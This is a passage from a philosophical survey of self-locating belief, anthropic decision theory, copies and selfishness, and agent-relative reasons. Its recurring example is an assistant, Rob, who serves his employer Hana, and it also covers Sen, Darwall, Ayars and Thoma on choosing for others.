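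The last claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which the researchers let only one person wake, Al on heads and the duplicate on tails, and put the other into a coma. Someone with Al's memories will wake however the coin lands, so Elga thinks that waking gives Al no evidence about the coin. An opponent might say that Al should trust his memory of being Al and infer that the coin landed heads. But then anyone who woke, even the duplicate, would be entitled to announce with relief, "I made it!" Elga also rejects a compromise that he credits to Jim Pryor, on which the memories still count as weak evidence and Al's credence in heads rises slightly above 10%.

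Weatherson objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that principles like Elga's usually involve confusing risk with uncertainty, because they assign a definite probability where an agent may have no basis for one. If he is right, there may be no number for p in Dr Evil's calculation. But the advice to surrender doesn't depend on p being exactly 1/2. Even if Dr Evil were 90% confident of being the original, he should surrender if the torture would be more than nine times as bad as the plan is good.

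Elga himself admits to some discomfort, because Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences like his and each facing torture if it surrendered. He would then have to think he was probably one of them, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr Evil with millions, and the fate of the Earth would depend on what Elga calls a "brain race".

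### A bet with copies

Dr Evil knew how many people were in his position, but the calculation is harder when the number of copies depends on something the agent is unsure about. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) discusses a case in which someone tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a machine creates one copy of a person, and if it lands tails, the machine creates two. Each copy is in a separate, identical room and can buy a ticket at price x that pays 1 on tails. What is the most she should pay?

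This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes on Monday and, if a coin landed tails, wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed tails. Halfers say 1/2, because she was certain to wake and so has learned nothing. Thirders say 2/3, because she might be in any of three situations that feel the same, and two of them involve tails. Elga's principle implies that the two tails awakenings are equally likely, but it does not settle the disagreement because it does not compare either with the heads awakening, which belongs to a different world.

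A further disagreement concerns the other copy's ticket. If the coin landed tails, the two copies are identical and will make the same choice, although neither causes the other's. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it brings about, so a copy should ignore the other's purchase. On evidential decision theory, she should also consider what her act is evidence of, and her buying a ticket is excellent evidence that the other copy buys one too. For a copy who wants the copies' total gain to be as large as possible, these views lead to the following maximum prices:

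| Credence in tails | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Two of the four combinations give the same price, 2/3, so as Armstrong points out, we cannot work out someone's credence from the price she accepts unless we also know her decision theory. The evidential thirder's price of 4/5 is too high because she counts the second copy twice, once in her credence and once in the winnings. At a price of 0.75, for example, copies who buy can expect to lose 0.375 on heads and gain only 0.25 on tails, with each outcome weighted by its chance of 1/2.

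Schwarz discusses a similar bet in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. Beauty wins $60 if the coin lands heads and loses $40 at each of her two awakenings if it lands tails. If she gives each result a credence of 1/2 and assumes that she will choose the same way both times, the bet is worth −$10. If she counted only the $40 loss from her present awakening, it would be worth +$10. Schwarz objects to the first calculation because it measures how good it would be to learn that she bets, and he thinks she should consider what the bet would cause.

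Much of this debate uses Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock, and later R. A. Briggs in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010), used them to support thirder-style betting. Armstrong replies that such arguments rely on an unstated assumption about how much each copy cares about the others. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs one that works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders, provided that an act can be evidence about what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information. Many philosophers accept that halfers should not bet at the odds that match their beliefs, and *Bayesian Beauty* notes that this makes it harder to treat credences as betting odds.

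### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong proposes to leave the disputed credences out. His theory is called anthropic because it concerns reasoning from one's own existence or position. It uses the probabilities that an outsider would give the coin, 1/2 for each side, and asks which choice would be best if every copy made it. The answer depends on what the copies want:

- If they value the total gain, buying is worth 1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2, so they should buy below 2/3.
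- If they value the average gain per copy, buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x, so they should buy below 1/2.

So at a price of 0.60, copies with the first goal should buy and copies with the second should not, even if they agree about the coin. Copies who care only about a cause, such as increasing shareholder value, should act like those who value the total, because two winning tickets bring the cause twice as much money as one.

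For copies who value the average, the price they should accept also depends on who else they care about. If they include 98 bystanders, tails gives 100 people an average gain of 2(1 − x)/100 and heads gives 99 people an average loss of x/99. Copies should then buy at any price up to about 0.66, close to the answer for those who value the total. Halfers have a similar difficulty, because their probabilities can change with the group of observers they think they belong to. Armstrong suggests that this puzzle about probability corresponds to a familiar one about averages.

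Armstrong still has to explain why an individual copy should do what would have seemed best before the toss. If there was an original Beauty, she could have committed her successors to the best choice, as long as they would remember it and share her preferences. For the case where the machine made the copies from nothing, Armstrong appeals to the principle that a problem's history is irrelevant when the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. On this principle, the copies should act as if there had been an original.

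The full theory extends this to agents who are not identical. Armstrong calls any restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach a *linking*. A linking is self-confirming if it will come true when both agents believe it. For example, two identical copies who believe they will choose alike will do so, whereas if they believed they would choose differently, they would both respond to that belief in the same way and still choose alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the outsider's probabilities. Her goal and the linking together determine her act, so she doesn't need to work out which copy she is.

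For example, suppose that each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value the ticket at 0.05 more. The copies can then assume that they will agree only at prices below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05, where the colour does not affect what they should do. Agents with conflicting interests also need an agreed way of dividing the gains, which Armstrong does not supply. Partly for this reason, he does not claim that his theory is ideal.

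*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies another approach, which keeps causal decision theory and looks for credences that lead to the choice that is best in advance. In one version of its framework, credences may depend on the decision problem and the agent's policy, but not on her utility function. Thirder credences meet this condition for the ticket. As we saw, a causal thirder who values the total buys below 2/3. If she values the average, her own ticket adds (1 − x)/2 to it on tails and subtracts x on heads, so buying is worth 2/3 × (1 − x)/2 − 1/3 × x, which is positive below 1/2. She reaches both of Armstrong's prices without considering the other copy's choice. Armstrong has shown that copies don't need to answer "which copy am I?", but the example does not show that the question has no answer.

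### What does a selfish copy want?

The copies so far have agreed about which outcomes are better, but Armstrong observes that identical agents need not agree. He compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Selfish copies, like Hana and Omar, share a centred utility function but want different outcomes, because each copy wants the winnings for herself.

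It is surprisingly hard to say what such a copy should pay. Armstrong gives the two possible copies the names Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On tails both exist, and on heads there is only one, who is equally likely to be either. A *physically* selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she has nothing at stake if Snow White alone exists. A *psychologically* selfish Beauty also disregards Snow White on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever copy exists, because that copy is mentally just like her. If the copies buy, Beauty assigns these utilities:

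| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

At a price of x, buying is worth 1/2 − 3x/4 to the physically selfish Beauty, so she should buy if the price is below 2/3. Buying is worth 1/2 − x to the psychologically selfish Beauty, so she should buy if the price is below 1/2.

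These results are less secure than those for copies with shared goals. Armstrong cannot derive them from a commitment by the original Beauty, because his principle about commitments does not cover successors whose preferences differ. He relies instead on the principle that agents should choose alike if their linked choices would give them the same utilities. The psychologically selfish copies then match those who value the average, and the physically selfish ones match those who value the total, except that every expected utility is halved. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could reject this principle, and suggests treating it as a deal that all selfish agents would like everyone to follow. But a selfish copy could want everyone else to keep the deal without seeing a reason to keep it herself.

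Choosing between the two kinds of selfishness is also much like taking a side in the old dispute between halfers and thirders about credences. A physically selfish Beauty who is awake knows that she exists, so she can cross out the row in which only Snow White does. If she rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1, she gets 1/3 for heads and 2/3 for tails, as a thirder would.

The difference between psychological and physical selfishness affects one of Armstrong's main applications. Nick Bostrom imagined a "presumptuous philosopher" who knows that the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. Using thirder-style reasoning, the philosopher becomes almost certain of the larger number before physicists have done the experiment that would settle it, and he offers to bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong argues that a selfish philosopher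 should bet only at even odds, since he would collect one prize if he was right, however many other philosophers also won. That holds if he is psychologically selfish, but a physically selfish philosopher should accept extreme odds, because he would very probably not exist in the smaller universe and so would lose nothing there.

Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. He thinks philosophers should start from what agents prefer and derive a useful notion of identity from that, instead of first deciding who counts as the same person.

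### A goal that reverses after copying

Selfish goals can also be unstable in another sense, even without a coin toss. Suppose a machine will copy Hana tonight. Her two successors, A and B, will both remember her life. A will wake with a red wristband and B with a blue one. A will then be able to give up 1 so that B gains 3.

Tonight, Hana regards both women as her future self and cares about them equally. She wants A to pay, because the two of them would be better off by 2 in total. In the morning, A sees the red band. She refuses to pay, because she no longer has any prospect of becoming B and would lose 1 and get nothing.

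In one sense, A still has the goal that Hana had. Hana and A each want things to go well for themselves and for whoever they will become. This is a single centred utility function, but its marked individual was Hana last night and is A this morning. B is one of Hana's successors but not one of A's, so A's goal does not include B's welfare. A friend who wanted both of Hana's successors to do well would still want A to pay.

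Copying alone does not make the women refuse. Suppose sleeves cover the wristbands, and each woman must say whether she would pay if she turned out to be A. If she treats their answers as linked, agreeing is worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1, so she agrees and changes her mind only when she sees the red band. But under causal decision theory, she refuses even before she sees her band, because if she is A, she loses 1 by agreeing, and if she is B, her answer does not affect whether A pays.

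### Choosing the policy in advance

Wei Dai, who has written about these problems on the forum LessWrong, approaches selfishness as a question of design. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways to build an agent that cares about itself:

- Its utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.
- Its utility could depend on the state of the world and never change, with a detailed description of the agent included from the start.
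- It could begin by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

A's behaviour fits the last design, since she stops caring about B when she sees a red band and B does not. Dai argues that an agent of this kind, like one whose utility depends on its perceptions, is not reflectively consistent, meaning that it would want to change its own way of deciding. His test is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays a larger sum, but only to those who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, an agent benefits from being one that would pay. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is only a loss, and both kinds of agent refuse. A commenter on the post thinks that copying makes the objection easier to see. An egoist who is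 about to be copied would want the copy who has the choice to give the other one 2 units of pleasure, but that copy would take 1 unit for itself instead.

An agent with a fixed description of itself avoids the reversal. Dai doubts that people are like this, because nobody is born with such a description in their brain. Another commenter answers that a brain could point to its owner without describing her, much as a number stored in a computer's memory can pick out a piece of data in whichever computer holds it. This explains well how Hana can care about herself, and the "revenue" line in a company's books works similarly. But it also explains why copying causes trouble. If someone copies the whole computer, the same number will pick out one piece of data in the original and another in the copy.

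Dai's own proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), is to choose the policy that looks best before one has observed anything, and to follow it whatever one then learns. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, someone who cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday should act as if she were all her copies at once. In Hana's case, the best policy tonight is for whoever gets the red band to pay. If A is updateless, she will follow this policy even though she can see that she is A.

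In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai is less confident that the approach is right. His list of unsolved problems begins with indexical values, meaning goals like A's. The theory only appears to deal with them, because its utility function applies to whole worlds rather than centred ones and so assumes that the agent has no such goals. Hana could still value the copies unequally, for instance by giving A twice as much weight as B, but the weights could not change when A saw her wristband.

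This leads to the objection that choosing a policy in advance replaces A's goal instead of serving it. A wants things to go well for A, and she best achieves that by keeping the money. If she pays, she acts on the sum of two centred functions, one with A as its marked individual and one with B. That sum doesn't depend on who has it, so it is an ordinary world-form goal and differs from A's.

Defenders can reply that Hana would have bound A to pay if she could, perhaps by placing some of A's money with a third party or by rewriting A's motives. This is true, and it gives Hana a good reason to take such steps tonight. But if she doesn't take them, it is hard to see why A should keep a commitment that nobody made. Much depends on whether A's refusal is more like a weak-willed person's failure to keep to a plan or a conflict of interest between two people. The comparison with weak will has some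 appeal for Beauty on Monday and Tuesday, since she is one woman who has lost a day's memories. A and B will live separate lives, so conflict of interest seems a better description of A's refusal.

Dai notes that an agent might also make its values consistent in more than one way. An artificial agent that kept narrowing its concern would judge by its present values and freeze them, so A would go on caring only about A. A human might decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and try to undo it. If A restored her values from one night earlier, she would care about B again, and if she restored those from before her first observation, she would not be selfish at all. Dai does not claim to know which of these A should do. She could be consistent at any of these points, so consistency alone is not enough to choose between them.

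The problem would not arise if the machine copied Rob instead, because both Robs would want Hana to have coffee and either would gladly let the other bring it. If it copied Hana, Rob would have to work out what he had wanted for her, since A and B could both claim to be the woman he works for.

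## What does it mean to want something for another person?

Rob has to work out what he wants for Hana on ordinary mornings too, though he may never notice. When she says that she wants coffee and he decides to help, he could form at least four goals:

- *His own coffee*: that he himself have coffee.
- *Hana's coffee*: that Hana have coffee.
- *His employer's coffee*: that whoever he works for have coffee.
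- *Hana's wishes*: that Hana get whatever she wants.

On a normal day, any of the last three would send him to the café for Hana, but they come apart when something changes. Suppose that she comes to prefer tea, or that Rob leaves her for a job with Omar while she still wants coffee, or that Rob mistakes a stranger for Hana and the stranger asks for tea. This is what he would do:

| Rob's goal | Hana now wants tea | Rob now works for Omar | Rob takes the stranger for Hana |
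|---|---|---|---|
| His own coffee | Drinks coffee | Drinks coffee | Drinks coffee |
| Hana's coffee | Brings Hana coffee | Brings Hana coffee | Brings the stranger coffee |
| His employer's coffee | Brings Hana coffee | Brings Omar coffee | Brings the stranger coffee |
| Hana's wishes | Brings Hana tea | Brings Hana coffee | Brings the stranger tea |

In the last column, what Rob does no longer matches what he wants. Unless he wanted his own coffee, he has failed, and he would go back to the café once he realised who the stranger was. He could also succeed by luck. Hana might have sold the firm to the stranger overnight. Rob would then have got what he wanted, without knowing it, if he wanted his employer to have coffee, but not if he wanted Hana to have it.

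Most people who hire an assistant probably hope he will combine the last two goals and want whoever he works for to get whatever that person wants. We can call this serving his principal. An assistant with this goal brings Hana tea when she changes her mind and wants tea, and stops bringing her anything when he goes to work for Omar.

If Rob's goal is for Hana to get what she wants, he could achieve it by changing what she wants, for instance by talking her out of coffee when the queue is long. If that seems like cheating, his goal was probably for her to get what she wanted before he tried to change her mind. Such goals also require someone to want something besides the fulfillment of another person's wishes. If Hana wanted only for Rob to get whatever he wants, and Rob wanted only the same for her, neither would have any reason to prefer coffee to tea.

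### Agent-relative and agent-neutral aims

Two of the goals in the table refer to Rob himself, as the drinker in *his own coffee* and as the employee in *his employer's coffee*. A utility function for either of these goals needs a marked individual, whereas a function of the form U(w) is enough for *Hana's coffee* and *Hana's wishes*. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the distinction goes back to *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where Thomas Nagel used the words "subjective" and "objective", and Derek Parfit introduced the present terms in 1984.

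Nagel assumed that a general principle lies behind every reason. It has the form: for every person p and every event A, if A has a certain feature, then p has a reason to promote A. If the description of the feature contains the variable p, the reason is agent-relative. If not, it is agent-neutral. Some standard examples are:

- Self-interest: if A will benefit p, then p has a reason to promote A.
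- Care for one's own child: if A will benefit p's child, then p has a reason to promote A.
- Utilitarianism: if A will benefit anyone at all, then p has a reason to promote A.

Self-interest and care for one's own child are agent-relative, while utilitarianism is agent-neutral. On Parfit's account, people who accept an agent-neutral theory all have the same aims, but people who accept an agent-relative theory may have different ones.

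Every principle mentions p in its second half, because a reason has to be somebody's reason and p must be able to do something about A. These mentions do not make a goal perspective-relative. If Hana and Rob share an aim and only Rob is near the café, he may be the only one with a reason to go in, but Parfit treated this as a difference in their circumstances, not their aims.

Philip Pettit tried to draw the distinction without general principles. He called a reason agent-relative if stating it fully requires a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, as in "it is in *his* interest". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this works only on some views of what reasons are. Suppose reasons are facts, and "a beer would please me" states the same fact as the sentence with the speaker's name in place of "me". Then a name could always replace the pronoun, and no reason would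 be agent-relative.

Rob's case also shows why the principle matters. "It will please Hana" could be his reason for going to the café whether he thinks that people should please their employers or that they should please anyone they can. He might even accept the principle that if A will get Hana coffee, then p has a reason to promote A. This counts as agent-neutral even though it names Hana, but it would be an extraordinary principle, since it implies that everyone on Earth has a reason to fetch her coffee. Rob more likely has an agent-neutral aim (that Hana have coffee) for an agent-relative reason (that she is his employer). He loses that reason when he goes to work for Omar, and the table shows what happens if he keeps the aim anyway.

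Written as a principle, "serve my principal" means that if A will serve p's principal, then p has a reason to promote A. The principle is agent-relative because the variable p occurs in the description of A. But it is not selfish, since Rob might stand in the rain for an hour to get Hana her coffee and gain nothing from it. An aim is agent-relative if its beneficiary is specified by her relation to the agent. In self-interest, the most familiar case, that relation is identity, but it can also be that of a child to a parent or an employer to an assistant.

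The principle must also specify a time. If Rob's aim were that all his employers, present and future, get as much as possible of what they want, he might let Hana down today to do more for Omar next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about theft. Someone who aimed only to steal as little as possible over her life would have a reason to steal today if that kept her from stealing more later.

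The entry also points out that a theory can be agent-relative even if it tells everyone to maximise *expected* happiness, no matter whose happiness it is. The expectations are presumably those of the person who acts, so the principle refers back to her. Rob and Hana could therefore want the same outcome and still have reasons to act differently, because they expect different things.

### Can an outcome be good relative to Rob?

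"Serve my principal" has an agent-neutral counterpart, which is to get as many people as possible to serve their principals. Suppose two other assistants are about to desert their employers, and Rob can stop them only by deserting Hana. If he accepts the neutral aim, he should desert her, because one desertion is better than two. Many people would say he should stay, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why by comparing outcomes.

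Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, illustrates the difficulty with an example. Franz can prevent Hans and Jens from committing a murder each, but only by committing one himself. If he ought not to, this cannot be because murders are worse than other deaths, since both options involve murder. To explain the prohibition, one could rank Franz's murders as worse than Hans's and Jens's combined. But Hans and Jens are under the same prohibition, so Hans's murders would also have to rank as worse than Franz's and Jens's combined, and Jens's as worse than Franz's and Hans's combined. No single ranking of outcomes can satisfy all three requirements.

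The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed that there could be more than one ranking of outcomes. In *Rights and Agency* (1982), he suggested reading moral valuations as "positional", so that they reflect how a state of affairs looks from where the evaluator stands. A year later, he asked why the value of what happened to Desdemona should be the same from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from that of someone who was not involved. If value is evaluator-relative in this way, Franz's murder can be worse than the other two relative to Franz, while Hans's is worse than the other two relative to Hans. Each of them can then follow the consequentialist rule of doing whatever has the best results, as long as "best" means best relative to him. Egoism already needs something similar because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* notes, it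 requires people to aim at different outcomes, and so to rank different outcomes as best.

Schroeder accepts that separate rankings have the right structure, but he objects that nobody has explained what they are rankings *of*. We understand what it means for one outcome to be better than another, but he thinks we have no ordinary notion of an outcome being good relative to a person. He compares the theory with what he calls "Agent-Relative Orangeology", on which people ought to bring about whatever is most orange-relative-to them. If "good-relative-to" is just a name for whatever makes the theory give the right answers, then the two theories are the same, and the word "good" adds only an appealing association with consequentialism.

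He considers several meanings for "good relative to". It cannot mean *good for*. If Rob keeps a promise to Hana at great sacrifice to himself, breaking it would have been better for him, yet the theory requires that keeping it be better relative to him. It might mean *good from Rob's point of view*, in the sense that things seem good to Rob. But Franz's situation is symmetrical, so his murder is not in fact worse than the other two combined, and the theory could explain why he must not commit it only by supposing that his point of view is mistaken. Or "good" might work like "I" and refer to a different property depending on who is speaking. Franz could then say that Hans speaks truly when he calls his own murders worse than Franz's, and add that Hans's murders are not worse. That would sound unnatural, whereas Franz can naturally say that Hans speaks truly when he says "I am in Boston" even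 though Franz is not in Boston.

In *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To*, Fritzson (2016) agrees that "good relative to" does not mean "good for", but he defends interpreting it in terms of points of view. He proposes that a person's favourable and unfavourable attitudes determine her point of view. This seems to avoid the charge of error, because Franz can mind his own murders more than other people's without believing anything false. But it makes the prohibition depend on what Franz minds. If he were happy to murder, his murders would no longer be especially bad relative to him, even though someone like that most needs the prohibition. One could appeal instead to what Franz *ought* to mind, but then his duties would explain the relative values, and Sen's followers wanted the values to explain the duties.

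Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, does without relative value. In his "de se consequentialism", value stays agent-neutral, and people assess outcomes as they appear from the first-person perspective. Franz would then assess his outcome as one in which "I commit a murder". Howard argues that this is enough to make consequentialism consistent with prohibitions like Franz's. Lewis treated the case of the two gods in a similar way.

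The dispute has more to do with Rob's duties than with his goals. A utility function only represents what someone prefers, and it isn't mysterious that Rob prefers one outcome and Omar's assistant prefers another. If Rob says that Hana's going without coffee is worse relative to him than Omar's going without, he tells us what he prefers but not why he *ought* to put Hana first. His agreement to work for her seems to explain that better than any ranking of outcomes.

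### Does Rob have to make Hana's goal his own?

If Rob goes to the café because he agreed to, he might not care at all whether Hana has coffee. Sen thought that the economists' model of rational choice had no room for people who act in this way. He called what they show *commitment*, and Schmid (2009), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, traces how his claims about it became more radical. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that commitment separates what people choose from what is good for them. In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), he said that it violates each of these assumptions about a person:

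1. Her welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
2. Her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
3. Her choices serve only her own goals.

If seeing Hana drink her coffee cheers Rob up, his welfare depends on what she consumes. If he fetches her coffee even though it won't cheer him up, he has some goal besides his own welfare. Neither case is very puzzling, because in both Rob may simply have the goal that Hana have coffee. Sen makes the more radical claim that Rob may serve Hana's goal even if it isn't one of his own.

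Sen anticipated the objection that anything Rob pursues is one of his goals, whatever he may think. Schmid makes this precise by defining a goal as whatever has to be the case for someone to have done what she intended. Suppose Rob intends to close the door, but a draught shuts it before he gets there. If he wanted the door closed, that desire is now satisfied, but he has not done what he intended. The same would be true if someone else closed it for him. Rob can act for Hana's benefit or on her orders, but the intention he acts on is still his own, so acting without a goal of one's own is, in this sense of "goal", a contradiction.

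Schmid adds that the problem disappears if a goal is just a state of affairs that somebody wants. Principals have goals of this sort, but they also intend to do things themselves, and a delegate can take over only the first sort of goal. If Hana wants there to be a coffee on her desk, Rob can bring about exactly what she wants. If she intends to make a good espresso herself, he cannot do that for her, even by making a perfect one.

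One of Sen's ideas was that committed people act *as if* they had a certain goal. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If they cooperate anyway, an economist can describe them as though each wanted the cooperative outcome most. Sen accepted such descriptions as formally adequate but thought they left out what was actually happening. He made the same point about Japanese employees who literally work themselves to death.

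Sen's other idea was that people act on the goals of those with whom they have a "sense of identity". Schmid argues that this cannot mean identifying with one other individual, because the harder Rob tried to want coffee as Hana, the more his efforts would be about himself and his attempt to be someone else. Schmid thinks Sen's better idea was about groups.

When two people play a duet, each aims to play her part. In Schmid's view, she has this aim only because they share the aim of playing the duet. An observer who knew only which notes each intended to play would miss what they were doing together. The shared aim does not require a group mind in addition to the players. Schmid compares someone who believes in a group mind to a spectator who watches twenty-two players for a whole football match and then asks when the teams will start playing.

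Schmid also describes a rare case in which a person has the shared goal without a corresponding aim of his own. Some passers-by are pushing a car together, and one of them suddenly feels estranged from what he is doing. He still thinks of moving the car as *our* goal, but he no longer aims to do his part. Schmid infers that sharing a goal gives people a reason to contribute, which, like any reason, they can fail to act on.

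In defending Sen this way, Schmid gives up the literal form of Sen's claim. He accepts that people who act together still pursue their own goals, but says that some of those goals cannot be described properly without mentioning a shared one. He also does not extend the defence to people who take up the goal of one other individual. It would cover Rob if he and Hana were getting the office ready for a meeting together and the coffee was his part of the work, but not if she sent him out for a cup he had no interest in.

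For an errand like that, "making a goal one's own" might mean two things. The first is that Rob must have some aim that gets him to the café, which is all the objection to Sen establishes. The second is that his aim would outlast Hana's, and he doesn't need an aim like that. If she texts him in the queue to say that she no longer wants coffee, an assistant who serves her wishes leaves. A worse assistant, who had made getting Hana's coffee his own cause, would stay in the queue.

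John Searle's account of reasons could explain why Rob goes to the café even if he does not care whether Hana has coffee. Searle holds that some reasons do not depend on desires. A man who has ordered a beer has a reason to pay for it, whatever he wants, and recognising that reason can make him want to pay. Rob's agreement with Hana would likewise give him a reason to go, and recognising it could make him want to. Schmid finds it too convenient that the desire appears just when Searle needs it. He suspects that nobody would care about such reasons without some earlier desire, such as the desire to be trustworthy. If Schmid is right, Rob may be aiming to be a reliable assistant, which is an aim about himself, although it serves Hana well.

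### Wanting something for Hana's sake

An assistant who wants only to be reliable does not fetch the coffee for Hana's sake. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), Stephen Darwall explains what acting for her sake would involve. He defines a person's good in terms of care, rather than defining care as wanting what is good for her. By his definition, something is good for Hana if one should want it for her for her own sake, that is, insofar as one cares about her. Darwall treats care as a familiar kind of sympathetic concern, which people can recognise without first having a theory of welfare. Care is directed at Hana herself, and desires about what happens to her follow from it.

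Two assistants could therefore both want Hana to have coffee, but for different reasons. One finds her bad-tempered without it, and the other cares about her. If coffee began to give her palpitations but still improved her temper, only the one who cares about her would have reason to reconsider. Darwall's account also makes sense of people who are too depressed to look after themselves. A depressed woman may know what would be good for her but feel no inclination to pursue it. She can see what someone who cared about her would want for her, but she does not currently care about herself.

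Caring about Hana is also different from serving her wishes. If she asks for a fifth coffee at 11 p.m., an assistant who wants only what is good for her might quietly bring her a decaf. Darwall contrasts care with respect, which involves giving weight to what a person wants and values because she is entitled to run her own life. Swapping in the decaf may be good for Hana, but it doesn't respect her, and most adults who employ an assistant would rather get what they asked for.

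One difficulty for Darwall is that people who care about someone want many things for her. A friend might want Hana, for Hana's own sake, to keep a promise that will make her life harder, but it would be odd to conclude from this that keeping it is good for her. Darwall could reply that the wish comes from concern for Hana's character rather than care in his sense. But he seems to need some idea of welfare already to sort a friend's wishes this way.

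### Deciding for someone else

Sometimes Hana wants Rob to choose for her as well as fetch things. Ayars (2021), in *Deciding for Others*, argues that judging what another person should do is already deciding for her. Ayars starts from expressivism, the view that saying what someone should do expresses a practical attitude, such as a decision, rather than describing a fact. This is easy to accept in one's own case. If Mary concludes that she should leave her marriage, she has, in a sense, decided to leave. It is less clear what attitude her friends express if they say that she should leave.

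When two friends discuss whether Mary should leave, Allan Gibbard thinks each is planning what to do if she is ever Mary, in exactly Mary's situation. The plan is *de se* because it concerns what the planner herself is to do. Ayars objects that the friends are talking about Mary, not themselves. Gibbard's view also makes it hard to see how they could disagree. If one says that Mary should leave and the other denies it, each has a plan only for herself, and these plans don't conflict, just as one person's happiness doesn't conflict with another's sadness. The view also has trouble with an egomaniac who believes that everyone should always do what is best for *him*. He accepts that if he is Mary, he should do what is best for Mary. But he doesn't accept that Mary should do what is best for Mary, because he knows that he isn't her.

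Ayars proposes instead that the friend who says Mary should leave has decided *that Mary leave*. She points out that people hand over decisions all the time, even though nobody can form another person's intentions. In a restaurant, a woman asks a companion who knows the menu to choose for her. He considers her tastes and budget and says, "You should get the burrito." If all goes well, she orders it, just as she would have acted on her own decision. The rules for other decisions also apply to his judgement. If there is only one burrito left, he cannot consistently decide that she is to have it and then order it for himself.

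People often judge that a stranger or an enemy should do something without feeling any urge to help. Ayars can allow for this because, following Abraham Roth, she distinguishes the person who makes a decision from the person whose job it is to carry it out. If a decision works as it should, it motivates the person who has to carry it out, even if someone else made it. When Hana sends Rob for coffee, she decides and he carries out the decision. Their roles reverse when she rings him from the café to ask what she should order. Rob could then choose well without caring whether she gets what he chooses, as long as he knows what she likes.

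The view also has consequences for agent-relative principles, because Ayars holds that it must be possible to carry out all of a person's decisions together. Suppose the café has one cup left and Rob thinks every assistant should get the last cup for his own employer. On Ayars's account, Rob has decided that he is to get it for Hana and that Omar's assistant is to get it for Omar, which cannot both happen. Ayars concludes that egoism, as philosophers usually state it, is incoherent for the same reason. Brian Medlin made a similar argument against egoism in 1957, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits James Dreier with noticing that the argument threatens agent-relative norms in general, including unselfish ones.

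Ayars's solution is that each assistant should *try* to get the cup, since both can try. She treats the case of a burglar the same way. The burglar thinks that the homeowner should call the police and that he himself should cut the phone lines, and he does not seem confused. Ayars replies that he should say only that the homeowner should try to call. To support this, she imagines Alice and Bob, who both want the same object, asking one adviser what to do. It would be very strange for the adviser to tell each of them to take it.

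The example is persuasive, perhaps because the adviser is answering both assistants and should give advice they can both follow. Somebody watching from another table doesn't have that job, and she could think each assistant should get the last cup for his employer without obviously contradicting herself. Ayars offers her account as the best version of expressivism and does not try to refute people who reject expressivism altogether, so one can accept what she says about the restaurant without accepting the rest. Rob decides for Hana when she rings to ask what she should order, but he may only have an opinion when he privately thinks she should drink less coffee.

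## By whose beliefs, attitude to risk and wishes should one choose for someone else?

Rob can choose Hana's order in a café if he knows what she likes, but he needs more than that when the results of a choice are uncertain. The best option then depends on credences, utilities and attitude to risk, which is how much one would give up on average to avoid a bad result. Hana and Rob may differ in any of these, so he has to decide whether to use hers or his own.

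Suppose Rob can either get Hana 40 euros for certain or take a gamble that gives her an even chance of 100 euros or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected payoff, 50 euros rather than 40. But an extra euro may matter less to Hana the more she already has. If her utility is the square root of the money she receives, the certain 40 euros give her a utility of √40, or about 6.3, while the gamble has an expected utility of 1/2 × √100 = 5. Rob should then take the 40 euros, even if he would gamble with his own money.

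Hana might also prefer the 40 because she hates the thought of ending up with nothing, although every euro matters equally to her. Expected utility theory cannot account for this if utility measures how much she values each outcome. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes several theories that can, including a popular one by Lara Buchak. On Buchak's theory, the gamble is worth its worst outcome plus r(p) times the possible improvement, where p is the chance of getting that improvement. Here that is 0 + r(1/2) × 100. If r(p) = p, the gamble is worth 50, the same as its expected utility. If r(p) = p², it is worth only 25, which is less than the sure 40.

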